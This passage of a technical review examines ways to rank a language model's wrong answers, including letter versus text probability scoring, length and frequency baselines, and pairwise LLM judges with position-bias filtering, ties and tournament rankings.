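Listing the options in the prompt can shrink the leftover probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models and found that after one worked example with lettered options, nearly all the probability fell on the options, but accuracy didn't always rise with it. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the correlation between the probability on the options and accuracy was 0.98 for text-davinci-003, the strongest OpenAI model they tested, and −0.84 for OPT 30B, a model trained only to predict the next token. Much of the gain in probability had little to do with the question.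 Listing the options without the question raised their total probability from about 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy rose only from 24% to 30%.

For models trained only on next-token prediction, they recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and applying the correction. For models trained on instructions, they recommend listing the options with letters and not applying the correction, which usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. They tested models from 2023 and earlier, and their advice is about finding the right option. But nearly all the models people use today have had instruction training, so a lettered list is the natural starting point.

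### Letters, texts and the mistakes students make

Scoring a letter avoids both earlier problems because each option is then a single token with one wording. Liu and colleagues compare the probabilities of wrong options with students' choices. They score the same options both ways, so their study shows how much the scoring method matters.

The 3,202 questions came from three educational testing platforms. Biology and mathematics had the most questions, followed by physics, reading comprehension, the humanities and social science. At least 50 students answered each question, and Liu and colleagues dropped questions that at most 5% of students got wrong. On average, 60.5% of students chose the correct option. The models were Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

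For the letter score, Liu and colleagues gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For the text score, they gave it only the question and computed the mean log-probability per token of each option's text. They then removed the correct option and correlated the three remaining probabilities with the shares of students who chose those options.

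| Model | Correlation by letter | Correlation by text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.341 | 0.131 |
| Llama 8B | 0.283 | 0.149 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.365 | 0.162 |
| Llama 70B | 0.296 | 0.176 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.352 | 0.183 |

The letter score did about twice as well, or better, for most of these models. The models' mistakes also matched the students' more often with letter scores. When a model's top-scoring letter was wrong, it was the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the model. With text scores, the range was 39% to 44%, not far above the 33% expected from a random pick among the three wrong options.

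Liu and colleagues suggest that letter scores match students better because students also compare the options side by side. A simpler explanation may be noise in the text score. Qwen 72B got 435 questions wrong by letter and 1,323 by text, so the text score was much worse even at finding the right answer. Differences in wording probably add noise that also hides any information the model has about the wrong options.

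Neither correlation measures closeness to the truth. Suppose a question asks for 1/2 + 1/3, which is 5/6, and the wrong options are 2/5, 3/4 and 1/6. Many students will choose 2/5 because they add the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, but 3/4 is far closer to 5/6. A model that gives 2/5 the most probability will agree with the students but fail to rank the closest option first. On other questions, the popular mistake may also be the nearest one, since people with partial knowledge often get close to the right answer. The study has no measure of closeness, so it can't separate these cases. It does establish that the probabilities of wrong options carry some information, and that part of it concerns which mistakes people make.

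### Letters the model would never write

Reading the probabilities of the answer letters from the first token assumes that the model's reply would begin with a letter. Chat models in 2024 often began with a phrase such as "Sure" or "The answer is". Suppose a model gives 0.95 to "The" as its first token, 0.002 to "B" and 0.001 to "C". B looks twice as likely as C, but the two letters together account for only 0.3% of the probability, and the model might still write "The answer is C". Including a worked example in the prompt, or an instruction to reply with a single letter, reduces the problem by moving probability onto the letters.

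Models that reason before answering raise a related difficulty. Their answer-letter probabilities reflect a quick guess before the reasoning and mostly repeat its conclusion afterwards.

### Options that gain from their position

A model may also favour a particular letter regardless of which option it labels. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question several times, shifting the options by one place each time so that each option appeared once at every letter.

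One of their examples shows how this can affect the ranking of wrong answers. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered A in all four orders, so it was right only when heat was listed as A. In the other three orders, heat got 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability on the letters, and the wrong option listed as A got nearly all the rest. The leading wrong answer was therefore "electrical" in one order, "solar" in another and "light" in the third. Anyone who asked in only one order would have got a clear but meaningless ranking of the wrong answers.

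Ok and colleagues separate two things that earlier bias scores had mixed together. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters, as a standard deviation. Questions with a stable answer contribute nothing to the unevenness, because their chosen option visits every letter equally often. Over all questions, therefore,

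$$\text{standard deviation of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

Suppose 40% of questions flip in one model, and the answers to those questions fall 55% on A and 15% on each other letter. The skew is 0.173, and multiplying it by the flip rate gives a combined score of 0.069. In another model only 16% of questions flip, but the answers to those questions all fall on A. The skew is 0.433, and the combined score is again 0.069. The combined score would hide that the second model is much more reliable on most questions.

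The models flipped most on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. In comparisons between a question that flipped and one that stayed stable, the flipping question had the smaller gap between those options about 85% of the time, measured from a single ordering of the options. Wrong options often share only a few percent of the probability, so their probabilities are likely to be close together and their ranking is probably less stable than the model's top choice. This is an inference, because Ok and colleagues track only the top choice.

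They also compared two remedies. Prior correction estimates the model's bias towards each letter and divides it out. The reversal product asks the question again with the options in reverse order and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Without either remedy, accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points on average depending on which letter held the correct option. A prior correction called PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points, the reversal product to 8.2, and the two together to 5.3. PriDe hardly changed the flip rate, while the reversal product removed about a third of the flips.

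But some of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. With the reversal product, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already been choosing that wrong option more often than any other. A ranking of wrong answers may likewise stay the same in every order and still be mistaken.

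Averaging log-scores over all the rotations makes sense for ranking wrong options. If the model's log-score for an option is $v(\text{option}) + b(\text{letter})$, then every option receives every $b$ once over a full set of rotations. The letter terms therefore cancel when two options are compared, leaving $v(a_1) - v(a_2)$. The reversal product cancels less because it pairs A with D and B with C, so a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. Even the full average cancels the letter preference exactly only if that preference is the same in every order, and the flips that remained after PriDe suggest that it often isn't.

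### Lists with no correct option

When every option is wrong, the probabilities over the list still add up to 1. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested how three commercial "decision models" divide them, Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. These models take a question and a list of choices and return a probability for each choice instead of a written reply. Some lists had no correct choice, such as a request that none of the listed software tools could handle. Jev and d1 answered every such list, giving the top choice an average probability of between 0.49 and 0.87. In a list of ten, an even split would give each choice 0.10.

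A high probability on a wrong answer is a poor estimate of correctness, but it could still be useful for ranking if that answer were much less wrong than the others. Another of Munot's experiments casts doubt on this. Munot gave the models lists of five copies of a correct choice, which differed only in position and in a random label. Each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. Instead, the average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for the other two models, which chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. The models would probably treat identical wrong answers no more evenly, so their probabilities could show a strong preference where there should be a tie.

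Jev's results also show why calibration gives little support to the method. On lists with exactly one correct choice, Jev was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 8 percentage points for the software tools and 3 for a set of human rights cases. Yet on the same two datasets, its probabilities for identical copies differed by 18 and 17 points.

Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions return probabilities to only two decimal places. When one choice takes most of the probability, several others are likely to come back as 0.00 or 0.01, which creates ties at the bottom of the ranking that log-probabilities normally avoid.

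### Which models can score a supplied answer

As of late 2026, the dependable way to get the NLL of a supplied answer is to run a model with public weights. NVIDIA's guide *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes the usual arrangement. The user sends the question and answer together and sets two options, one that requests log-probabilities and one, called echo, that makes the server repeat the input. The server then returns the log-probability of each input token. For tests of this kind, a later version of the guide has users specify the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, presumably to find where the question ends and the answer begins. The hardware is within reach of most research groups. Ok and colleagues ran models of up to 72 billion parameters on one graphics processor each, or two for the largest.

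Closed models offer much less, and this limits which wrong answers a user can rank.

| Model | What the user gets | What the user can rank |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Log-probability of every supplied token | Any answers, by text or letter |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in some configurations | Up to five alternatives for each token the model writes | Lettered options, if their letters are among the five |
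| Gemini 3.0 Pro and the Claude models | Text only | Nothing by probability |
| Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions | A probability for each supplied choice | Supplied choices, but not by NLL |

The limit of five matters more for wrong options than for right ones. If a model gives nearly all the probability to the correct letter, the remaining places may go to "The" or to a lower-case letter, and an improbable wrong option may not appear.

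Because of such restrictions, Yao and colleagues had probabilities from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o only for answers those models had written themselves, although they could compute the NLL of any answer under Llama 3 8B. Their logit-based results for the two GPT models therefore cover only how each model ranks its own mistakes. With the prompted methods, they could also use GPT-4o to rank the mistakes of weaker models.

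Decision models come closest to filling this gap, since they accept choices as long as a paragraph, and those choices could be two wrong answers. But they return the probability of selecting an answer given an instruction and the other choices, which is closer to a prompted comparison than to the likelihood of the answer's text.

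## Baselines from answer length and answer frequency

If an evaluator orders 60% of wrong-answer pairs correctly, this suggests that it can recognise degrees of error, unless always picking the longer answer would also get 60% right. To check for this, Yao and colleagues include two simple rules, based on answer length and answer frequency, that don't use an evaluator.

A rule that always picks the longer answer can be surprisingly hard to beat. *JudgmentBench* (2026) uses generated texts made to differ in quality, and the better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that people compared. The human judges picked the better text only 66.9% of the time, so the length rule would have been much more accurate than they were.

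A length baseline can also show that another measure is mostly tracking length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried to predict whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right by counting words such as "maybe" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the count had an AUROC of 0.807. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474.

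### Preferring the longer answer

The length rule is

$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(\mathrm{len}(a_1) - \mathrm{len}(a_2)\big)$$

Yao and colleagues cite *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) to support the theory that more written-out reasoning makes a better attempt, but that paper is about which examples to train a model on. In one of its experiments, a model trained on 1,000 of the longest examples in a dataset scored 6.83 or 6.97 on a chat test, depending on how the examples were picked, and one trained on the full million scored 7.22. Long examples therefore make efficient training data, but this doesn't imply that the longer of two wrong answers is less wrong.

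The length rule did no better than guessing in Yao and colleagues' main experiments. Its overall accuracy was 0.489 on all pairs, 0.488 on the half with the largest differences in length, and 0.474 on the tenth with the largest differences, where the opposite rule would have scored about 0.53. Even within a single task, whether the rule beat guessing depended on which model wrote the texts. On the biographies with the largest length differences, its accuracy was 0.568 for GPT-3.5's texts but 0.425 for Llama 3 8B's and 0.408 for GPT-4o's.

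Results from newer models give no more reason to prefer longer answers. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong reasoning attempt on four benchmarks was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. The pattern varies by model, however. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% in the longest group, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in its longest group was 84.4%, a few points below its best.

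Hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more errors, which probably explains much of the link between length and error. A question's difficulty affects all answers to it equally, so this part of the link can't help to rank two answers to the same question. Length can also have different causes. In the routes example, an answer may be long because the model adds up every road carefully, or because it starts over three times and then guesses. The link therefore doesn't justify simply preferring the shorter wrong answer.

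Whether length works also depends on how the test set was built. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined RewardBench and JudgeBench, two common tests for models that judge answers. Among pairs with clearly different lengths, the longer answer was better 49.9% and 49.7% of the time, respectively. Length is therefore no better than chance at predicting the better answer in these two sets, but it is right nearly every time in JudgmentBench, so it makes sense to run this baseline on every new test set.

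### Preferring the more frequent answer

The frequency rule uses the share of the $m$ samples that give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{sr}(a_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a_j), \qquad f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(\mathrm{sr}(a_1) - \mathrm{sr}(a_2)\big)$$

Suppose the shortest route has length 5, and ten samples give 5 twice, 8 three times, 9 twice, 11 twice and 14 once. The eight wrong samples form 28 pairs. In five of these, both samples give the same answer, so there is nothing to rank. The other 23 are as follows:

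| Answers compared | Number of pairs | Shares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 6 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 8, correct |
| 8 and 11 | 6 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 8, correct |
| 8 and 14 | 3 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 8, correct |
| 9 and 11 | 4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | Tie |
| 9 and 14 | 2 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 9, correct |
| 11 and 14 | 2 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 11, correct |

The rule gets 19 of 23 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.83 if ties count as errors. If one of the samples that gave 8 had given 11 instead, 11 would appear three times and 8 twice. The rule would then get 7 pairs right and 12 wrong, and its accuracy would drop to 0.30. A single sample can make this much difference because the most popular wrong answer is in most of the pairs.

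Yao and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.328 on all pairs, 0.559 on the half with the largest gaps in frequency and 0.566 (0.554 in their text) on the top tenth. Ties seem to explain why the first figure is far below chance, since many wrong answers appear equally often in ten samples. If ties counted as errors and the rule was right on about 56% of untied pairs, about 41% of all pairs must have been tied.

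Even the 0.559 comes mostly from shortest-path questions, where the rule scored 0.582, 0.605 and 0.548 for the three generators on the half with the largest gaps. On the two multiple-choice tasks, its six scores average exactly 0.500. One possible reason is that a network has few short routes and many long ones, so good attempts are more likely to coincide than bad ones. In a multiple-choice question, someone other than the model wrote the wrong options, and the popular one may just be the most tempting. The advantage also disappeared on the harder test of chess puzzles and varied network problems, where the rule scored 0.505 on the top half and 0.478 on the top tenth.

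The frequency rule doesn't work on biographies. No two samples match word for word, so every biography has a share of 0.1 and every pair ties. Grouping texts by meaning would require a model's judgement, so the rule would then depend on an evaluator. The overall figures for frequency therefore leave out biographies, while those for length include them. Short answers need tidying so that "11", "11 km" and "total weight: 11" count as one answer.

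### How many samples it takes

Ten samples are too few to measure small differences in frequency. Suppose a model gives the answer 8 with probability 0.2 and 11 with probability 0.1. In ten samples, 8 will appear more often than 11 about 62% of the time, the two will tie 20% of the time, and 11 will lead 18% of the time. With 80 samples, 8 will lead about 94% of the time.

A proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general limit. It concerns the most frequent answer, but its central step applies to any two answers whose probabilities differ by $\gamma$. With $K$ independent samples, the chance that the likelier answer fails to lead is at most

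$$e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

If the gap is half as large, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many samples. The limit can overstate how many samples are needed. For a gap of 0.1, it requires about 600 samples for a 95% guarantee, far more than the example needs.

Taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of which answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, a majority vote over more samples is more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a majority vote over 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The vote was less likely than the single sample to be right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

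### Why wrong answers recur

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives the usual argument for majority voting, which is that correct answers cluster while errors disperse. This argument gives no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. If errors did disperse, most wrong answers would appear only once, and frequency couldn't rank them. Like the probability rule, the frequency rule works only if errors cluster near the correct answer. There is plenty of evidence that errors cluster, but little evidence that they cluster there.

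Althoubi measured clustering as the chance that two wrong samples for the same question agree. In the routes table above, 5 of the 28 pairs agree, so the chance is 0.18. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with written reasoning switched on and off, and the chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771, leaving fewer than a quarter of wrong pairs with two different answers to rank.

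Different models also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choices. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As accuracy improves, a set of mistakes shared by most models may therefore remain.

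In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and each had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Its actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across questions. On seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models agreed, and in six of these the answer key was wrong or several options were correct, so the most popular "wrong" answers were often right.

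In other cases, an answer's frequency measures how attractive its wording is and has little to do with the question. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages needed to answer them, and asked GPT-4o each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and asked the model to choose from the options alone, it still strongly favoured certain options, sometimes the same ones as before.

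*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined why models make the same mistakes. Four models gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 questions, and four of these cases were genuine. In one, every model reported an energy of 1900 kJ/mol, when the expected answer was the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. In another, they named the right compound but left out details of its three-dimensional structure. Most chemists would call both near misses, although a proxy that compared 1900 with 11.44 would rate the first as far off. In a third case, all four models made the same faulty assumption about an accelerating wheel and answered 2500 revolutions instead of 3536. This answer came from a misconception, but its frequency doesn't distinguish it from the near misses.

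People share misconceptions too, and models tend to learn them. Liu and colleagues compared models' mistakes with students' most common ones and found at least as much overlap for the largest Qwen 2.5 model as for the smallest, even though the larger model is wrong less often.

Counting answers from several models instead of one doesn't solve this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, compared with about five expected by chance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

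Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing models from different families helps so little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim at the rate

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both would accept 9.8% of them at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second. The actual shared rate fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across families, and with a second way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly.

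### When frequency is worth computing

Counting is worthwhile when answers are short, samples are plentiful and there is no budget for a judge. It takes almost no extra work once the answers have been sampled. It is also hard to beat as a baseline for finding right answers. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of model, benchmark and method for weighting votes by confidence, and none was significantly better than a plain count. Ding found that, on hard questions, stopping once a consensus formed could reduce the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

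Counting can also uncover mistakes in the answer key. *The Shared Word* (2026), which presents a test built from Dutch word puzzles, had 18,866 different responses marked wrong, too many to check by hand. It reviewed every one that occurred at least six times and added the valid ones to the key. This check would be sensible before ranking wrong answers, since a correct answer among them would distort every pair it appears in.

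Without an answer key, the samples may include right answers that frequency ranks too low. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 samples per question from three models. When the majority vote was wrong, the right answer was still among the samples 43% of the time. Training a model on the counts can increase the error. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer and 10 are right. Rewarding the most frequent answer makes the wrong one more likely in the next round of samples, so its lead grows.

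## Asking the model to choose between two wrong answers

An evaluator can also read two wrong answers side by side and state which it prefers. Yao and colleagues use a short prompt that tells the evaluator to select the preferred output "based on their correctness", followed by the question and the two answers under the headings Output 1 and Output 2. The evaluator must give its reasoning in fewer than 100 words and name either 1 or 2 as the preferred output on the last line, so it can't declare a tie.

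The prompt doesn't mention that both answers are wrong. This may matter, because a single error can settle a comparison between a right answer and a wrong one. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had GPT-5-mini compare GPT-5.2's solutions to mathematics, chess and general exam questions. When only one solution was correct, most of GPT-5-mini's votes went to it in 78% to 88% of pairs, depending on the test. When both answers are wrong, an error in one is no reason to prefer the other. An evaluator that expects one answer to be right might stop at the first error it finds and accept the other answer without checking it. Yao and colleagues didn't test a prompt that says both answers are wrong. On questions without an answer key, nobody could be sure that the statement was true.

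"Correctness" is also a vague criterion for wrong answers. In the film puzzle from Knowledge Crosswords, one wrong answer filled more blanks and the other satisfied more facts, and the prompt doesn't specify which matters more. Guan and Du found that specific criteria helped. They compared five narrow questions, about things such as logical soundness and domain knowledge, with five repetitions of a general question about which solution is better. Their test on chess moves comes closest to ranking wrong answers, because moves vary in quality by degree. Stockfish put White's average advantage at 1.98 pawns after the moves GPT-5.2 selected using the narrow questions, and at 1.52 after those it selected using the general one. It would probably help to tell the evaluator what counts as less wrong, for instance that a shorter valid route beats a longer one.

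A forced choice can also hide a good reason for not choosing. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, where a person has no reason to prefer either option, from conflict, where a person has strong reasons for choosing each. Their work is about people, but both situations can arise with wrong answers. Two routes of length 8 give no reason to prefer either, while the film puzzle gives a reason for each answer. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

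### Position bias and the order-consistency filter

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, separated it from random variation by giving four small open models the same 100 pairs of answers again. Repeating a pair in the same order never changed a verdict, but swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

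The favoured position depends partly on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models compared pairs of summaries of newspaper articles, with each pair shown in both orders. The models contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, they favoured the position next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Yao and colleagues put the question before the answers, so Output 1 may have had an advantage, but they don't report which position was chosen more often.

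One model can favour opposite positions in different tests. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose whichever answer came second in 273 of the 329 cases where order affected its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first position on 21 of 29 questions. A fixed penalty for one position therefore wouldn't work across prompts.

Yao and colleagues instead ask about each pair twice, in both orders. Let $PC(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q)$ be the verdict when $a_1$ appears first, with a value of 1 if the evaluator prefers $a_1$ and −1 if it prefers $a_2$. The order-consistency filter is

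$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(PC(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) - PC(a_2 \succ a_1 \mid q)\big)$$

Take $a_1$ to be the route of length 8 and $a_2$ the route of length 11:

| Case | 8 shown first | 11 shown first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner twice | Prefers 8 (1) | Prefers 8 (−1) | ½(1 + 1) = 1 |
| Winner changes with position | Prefers 8 (1) | Prefers 11 (1) | ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| One verdict is a tie | Prefers 8 (1) | Tie (0) | ½(1 − 0) = ½ |

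The filter keeps the first verdict and discards the second. The third result, ½, isn't a value the preference function allows. With this prompt it could arise only if a reply contained no readable verdict and the program recorded a 0. In Yao and colleagues' pseudocode, only 1 and −1 count as preferences, so ½ would not. Someone who does offer a tie option could keep such cases as weak preferences, which would raise coverage but probably lower accuracy.

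### How many verdicts survive

| Evaluator | Verdicts that survive the swap | Accuracy before the filter | Accuracy after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.6% | 0.496 | 0.533 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 0.494 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 0.562 | 0.624 |

An evaluator that chose at random for every verdict would pick the same answer in both orders half the time. GPT-4o's survival rate is only slightly above 50%, and the other two models' rates are far below it, which suggests that most of those two models' verdicts were determined by position. An evaluator that ignored the answers and chose one position 93% of the time would have a survival rate of 13%, about the same as GPT-3.5's.

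The filter improves accuracy by removing verdicts that were no better than guesses. If the survival rates and accuracies in the table cover the same pairs, GPT-4o was right on about 47% of the pairs that the filter discarded:

$$\frac{0.562 - 0.598 \times 0.624}{0.402} \approx 0.47$$

The same calculation gives 48% for Llama 3 8B and 49% for GPT-3.5. Shaik and colleagues found similar results on JudgeBench, where their models' first verdicts matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdicts didn't flip and 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdicts did.

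This improvement takes many calls, 90 to check the 45 pairs from one question. With GPT-4o, about 27 pairs survive and about 17 of those are in the right order. With GPT-3.5, about six survive and three are in the right order. Each surviving verdict takes 3.3 calls to GPT-4o, 7 to Llama 3 8B and nearly 16 to GPT-3.5. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a model's internal activity just before its first verdict, which could make some second calls unnecessary. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85, depending on the model, but the method requires open weights and they didn't measure how many calls it would save.

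Evaluators make fewer consistent mistakes when the quality differences are clearer. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models pairs of passages that people had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. The models had to choose one passage from each pair, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the choice changed when they swapped the order. The choice changed on 24% to 45% of pairs, but the models chose the worse passage in both orders on only 4% to 10%. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. By the figures in the table above, GPT-4o consistently preferred the worse of two wrong answers on about 22% of pairs and the better one on about 37%. Errors in the correctness proxies may account for part of the difference. But many of Yu and colleagues' pairs also matched a relevant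 passage with an irrelevant one, which is more like comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

The probability a model gives its verdict doesn't reliably identify the doubtful pairs. Yu and colleagues' models gave more than 95% probability to each of their two contradictory verdicts on about three quarters of the pairs that flipped.

### Offering a tie

Letting the evaluator call a tie often makes its verdicts less consistent when used on its own. When Zarei and colleagues added the option, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rose from 27% to 39% of pairs, because it often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%.

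The tie option worked better when the evaluators first wrote an analysis of each summary and then judged one criterion at a time. This reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without the analysis or the tie option. But the evaluators called a tie in both orders on at least half of the comparisons, and the same summary won in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Someone collecting training pairs would therefore lose most of the comparisons, though some of the ties may be accurate.

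A stronger evaluator may be more decisive. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked GPT-5 to compare pairs of answers directly, with ties allowed. GPT-5 had given both answers in each pair the same score, although one was better. In the direct comparison, it picked a winner on 97.9% of the pairs and was right on 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences in quality to 94.1% for large ones.

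### Biases that the filter misses

Swapping the order of the answers can't reveal a bias based on a property of the answers themselves, such as length. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs when length varied freely, and 57% after the researchers held the summaries to a fixed length.

The language of the answers can also affect the choice. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven evaluators pairs of exam answers, one in English and one in another language. Most evaluators favoured the English answer, at least when the question was also in English, and the language of the answers generally mattered more than the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues averaged over both answer orders for every model except GPT-5.1, so position can't explain the general pattern.

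They also checked whether the evaluators simply preferred text to which they assigned higher probability. For one evaluator, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity (the mean NLL per token) was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Its preference for English remained when the two answers were equally probable. Someone comparing wrong answers should therefore keep both in one language and, where possible, at similar lengths.

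### From pairs to a ranking

Surviving verdicts can serve directly as training pairs, but picking the least wrong of ten answers requires combining them. The simplest way is to count each answer's wins. This is fair if every pair has a verdict, but the filter leaves some answers with more verdicts than others. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each answer a score $s$ such that

$$P(a_i \text{ beats } a_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

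Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely. For example, if one answer beats another 75% of the time, their scores differ by about 1.1. *Who can we trust?* (2026) first corrects the evaluator's probabilities for position bias, because otherwise the scores would partly reflect the order in which the answers were presented.

Comparing every pair becomes expensive as the number of answers grows. Guan and Du describe several cheaper tournaments, and swapping doubles the number of calls in each:

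| Format | Comparisons for 8 answers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | Each answer meets all the others |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | An answer leaves after two losses |
| Swiss | 12 | Answers with similar records meet in each of three rounds |
| Knockout | 7 | An answer leaves after one loss |

Guan and Du found in their tests that the formats that use fewer comparisons performed about equally well. They attribute the knockout's reliability to most questions having several correct candidates, so losing one early did little harm. A set of wrong answers may have only one that is least wrong, and it has to win three matches in a row. Suppose the evaluator has GPT-4o's accuracy and survival rate from the table above, and a coin toss decides every flipped pair. The less wrong answer then wins each match about 57% of the time, so the least wrong answer wins the tournament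 about 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking at random.

A sorting algorithm can rank ten answers with at most 25 comparisons, but only if the verdicts contain no cycles. If there are cycles, the number of comparisons needed to sort $N$ texts grows with $N^2$ instead of $N \log N$, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out.

### Cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a model's pairwise verdicts on three answers to the same instruction fit no ranking. The rate was 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5, both now old models. Random verdicts would form cycles in 25% of triples. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent more often when the answers were close in quality and when its position bias was strong. Allowing ties worsened both the position bias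 and the inconsistency.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend an old measure called the coefficient of consistency, which requires no answer key. If there are $n$ answers and answer $i$ wins $w_i$ comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

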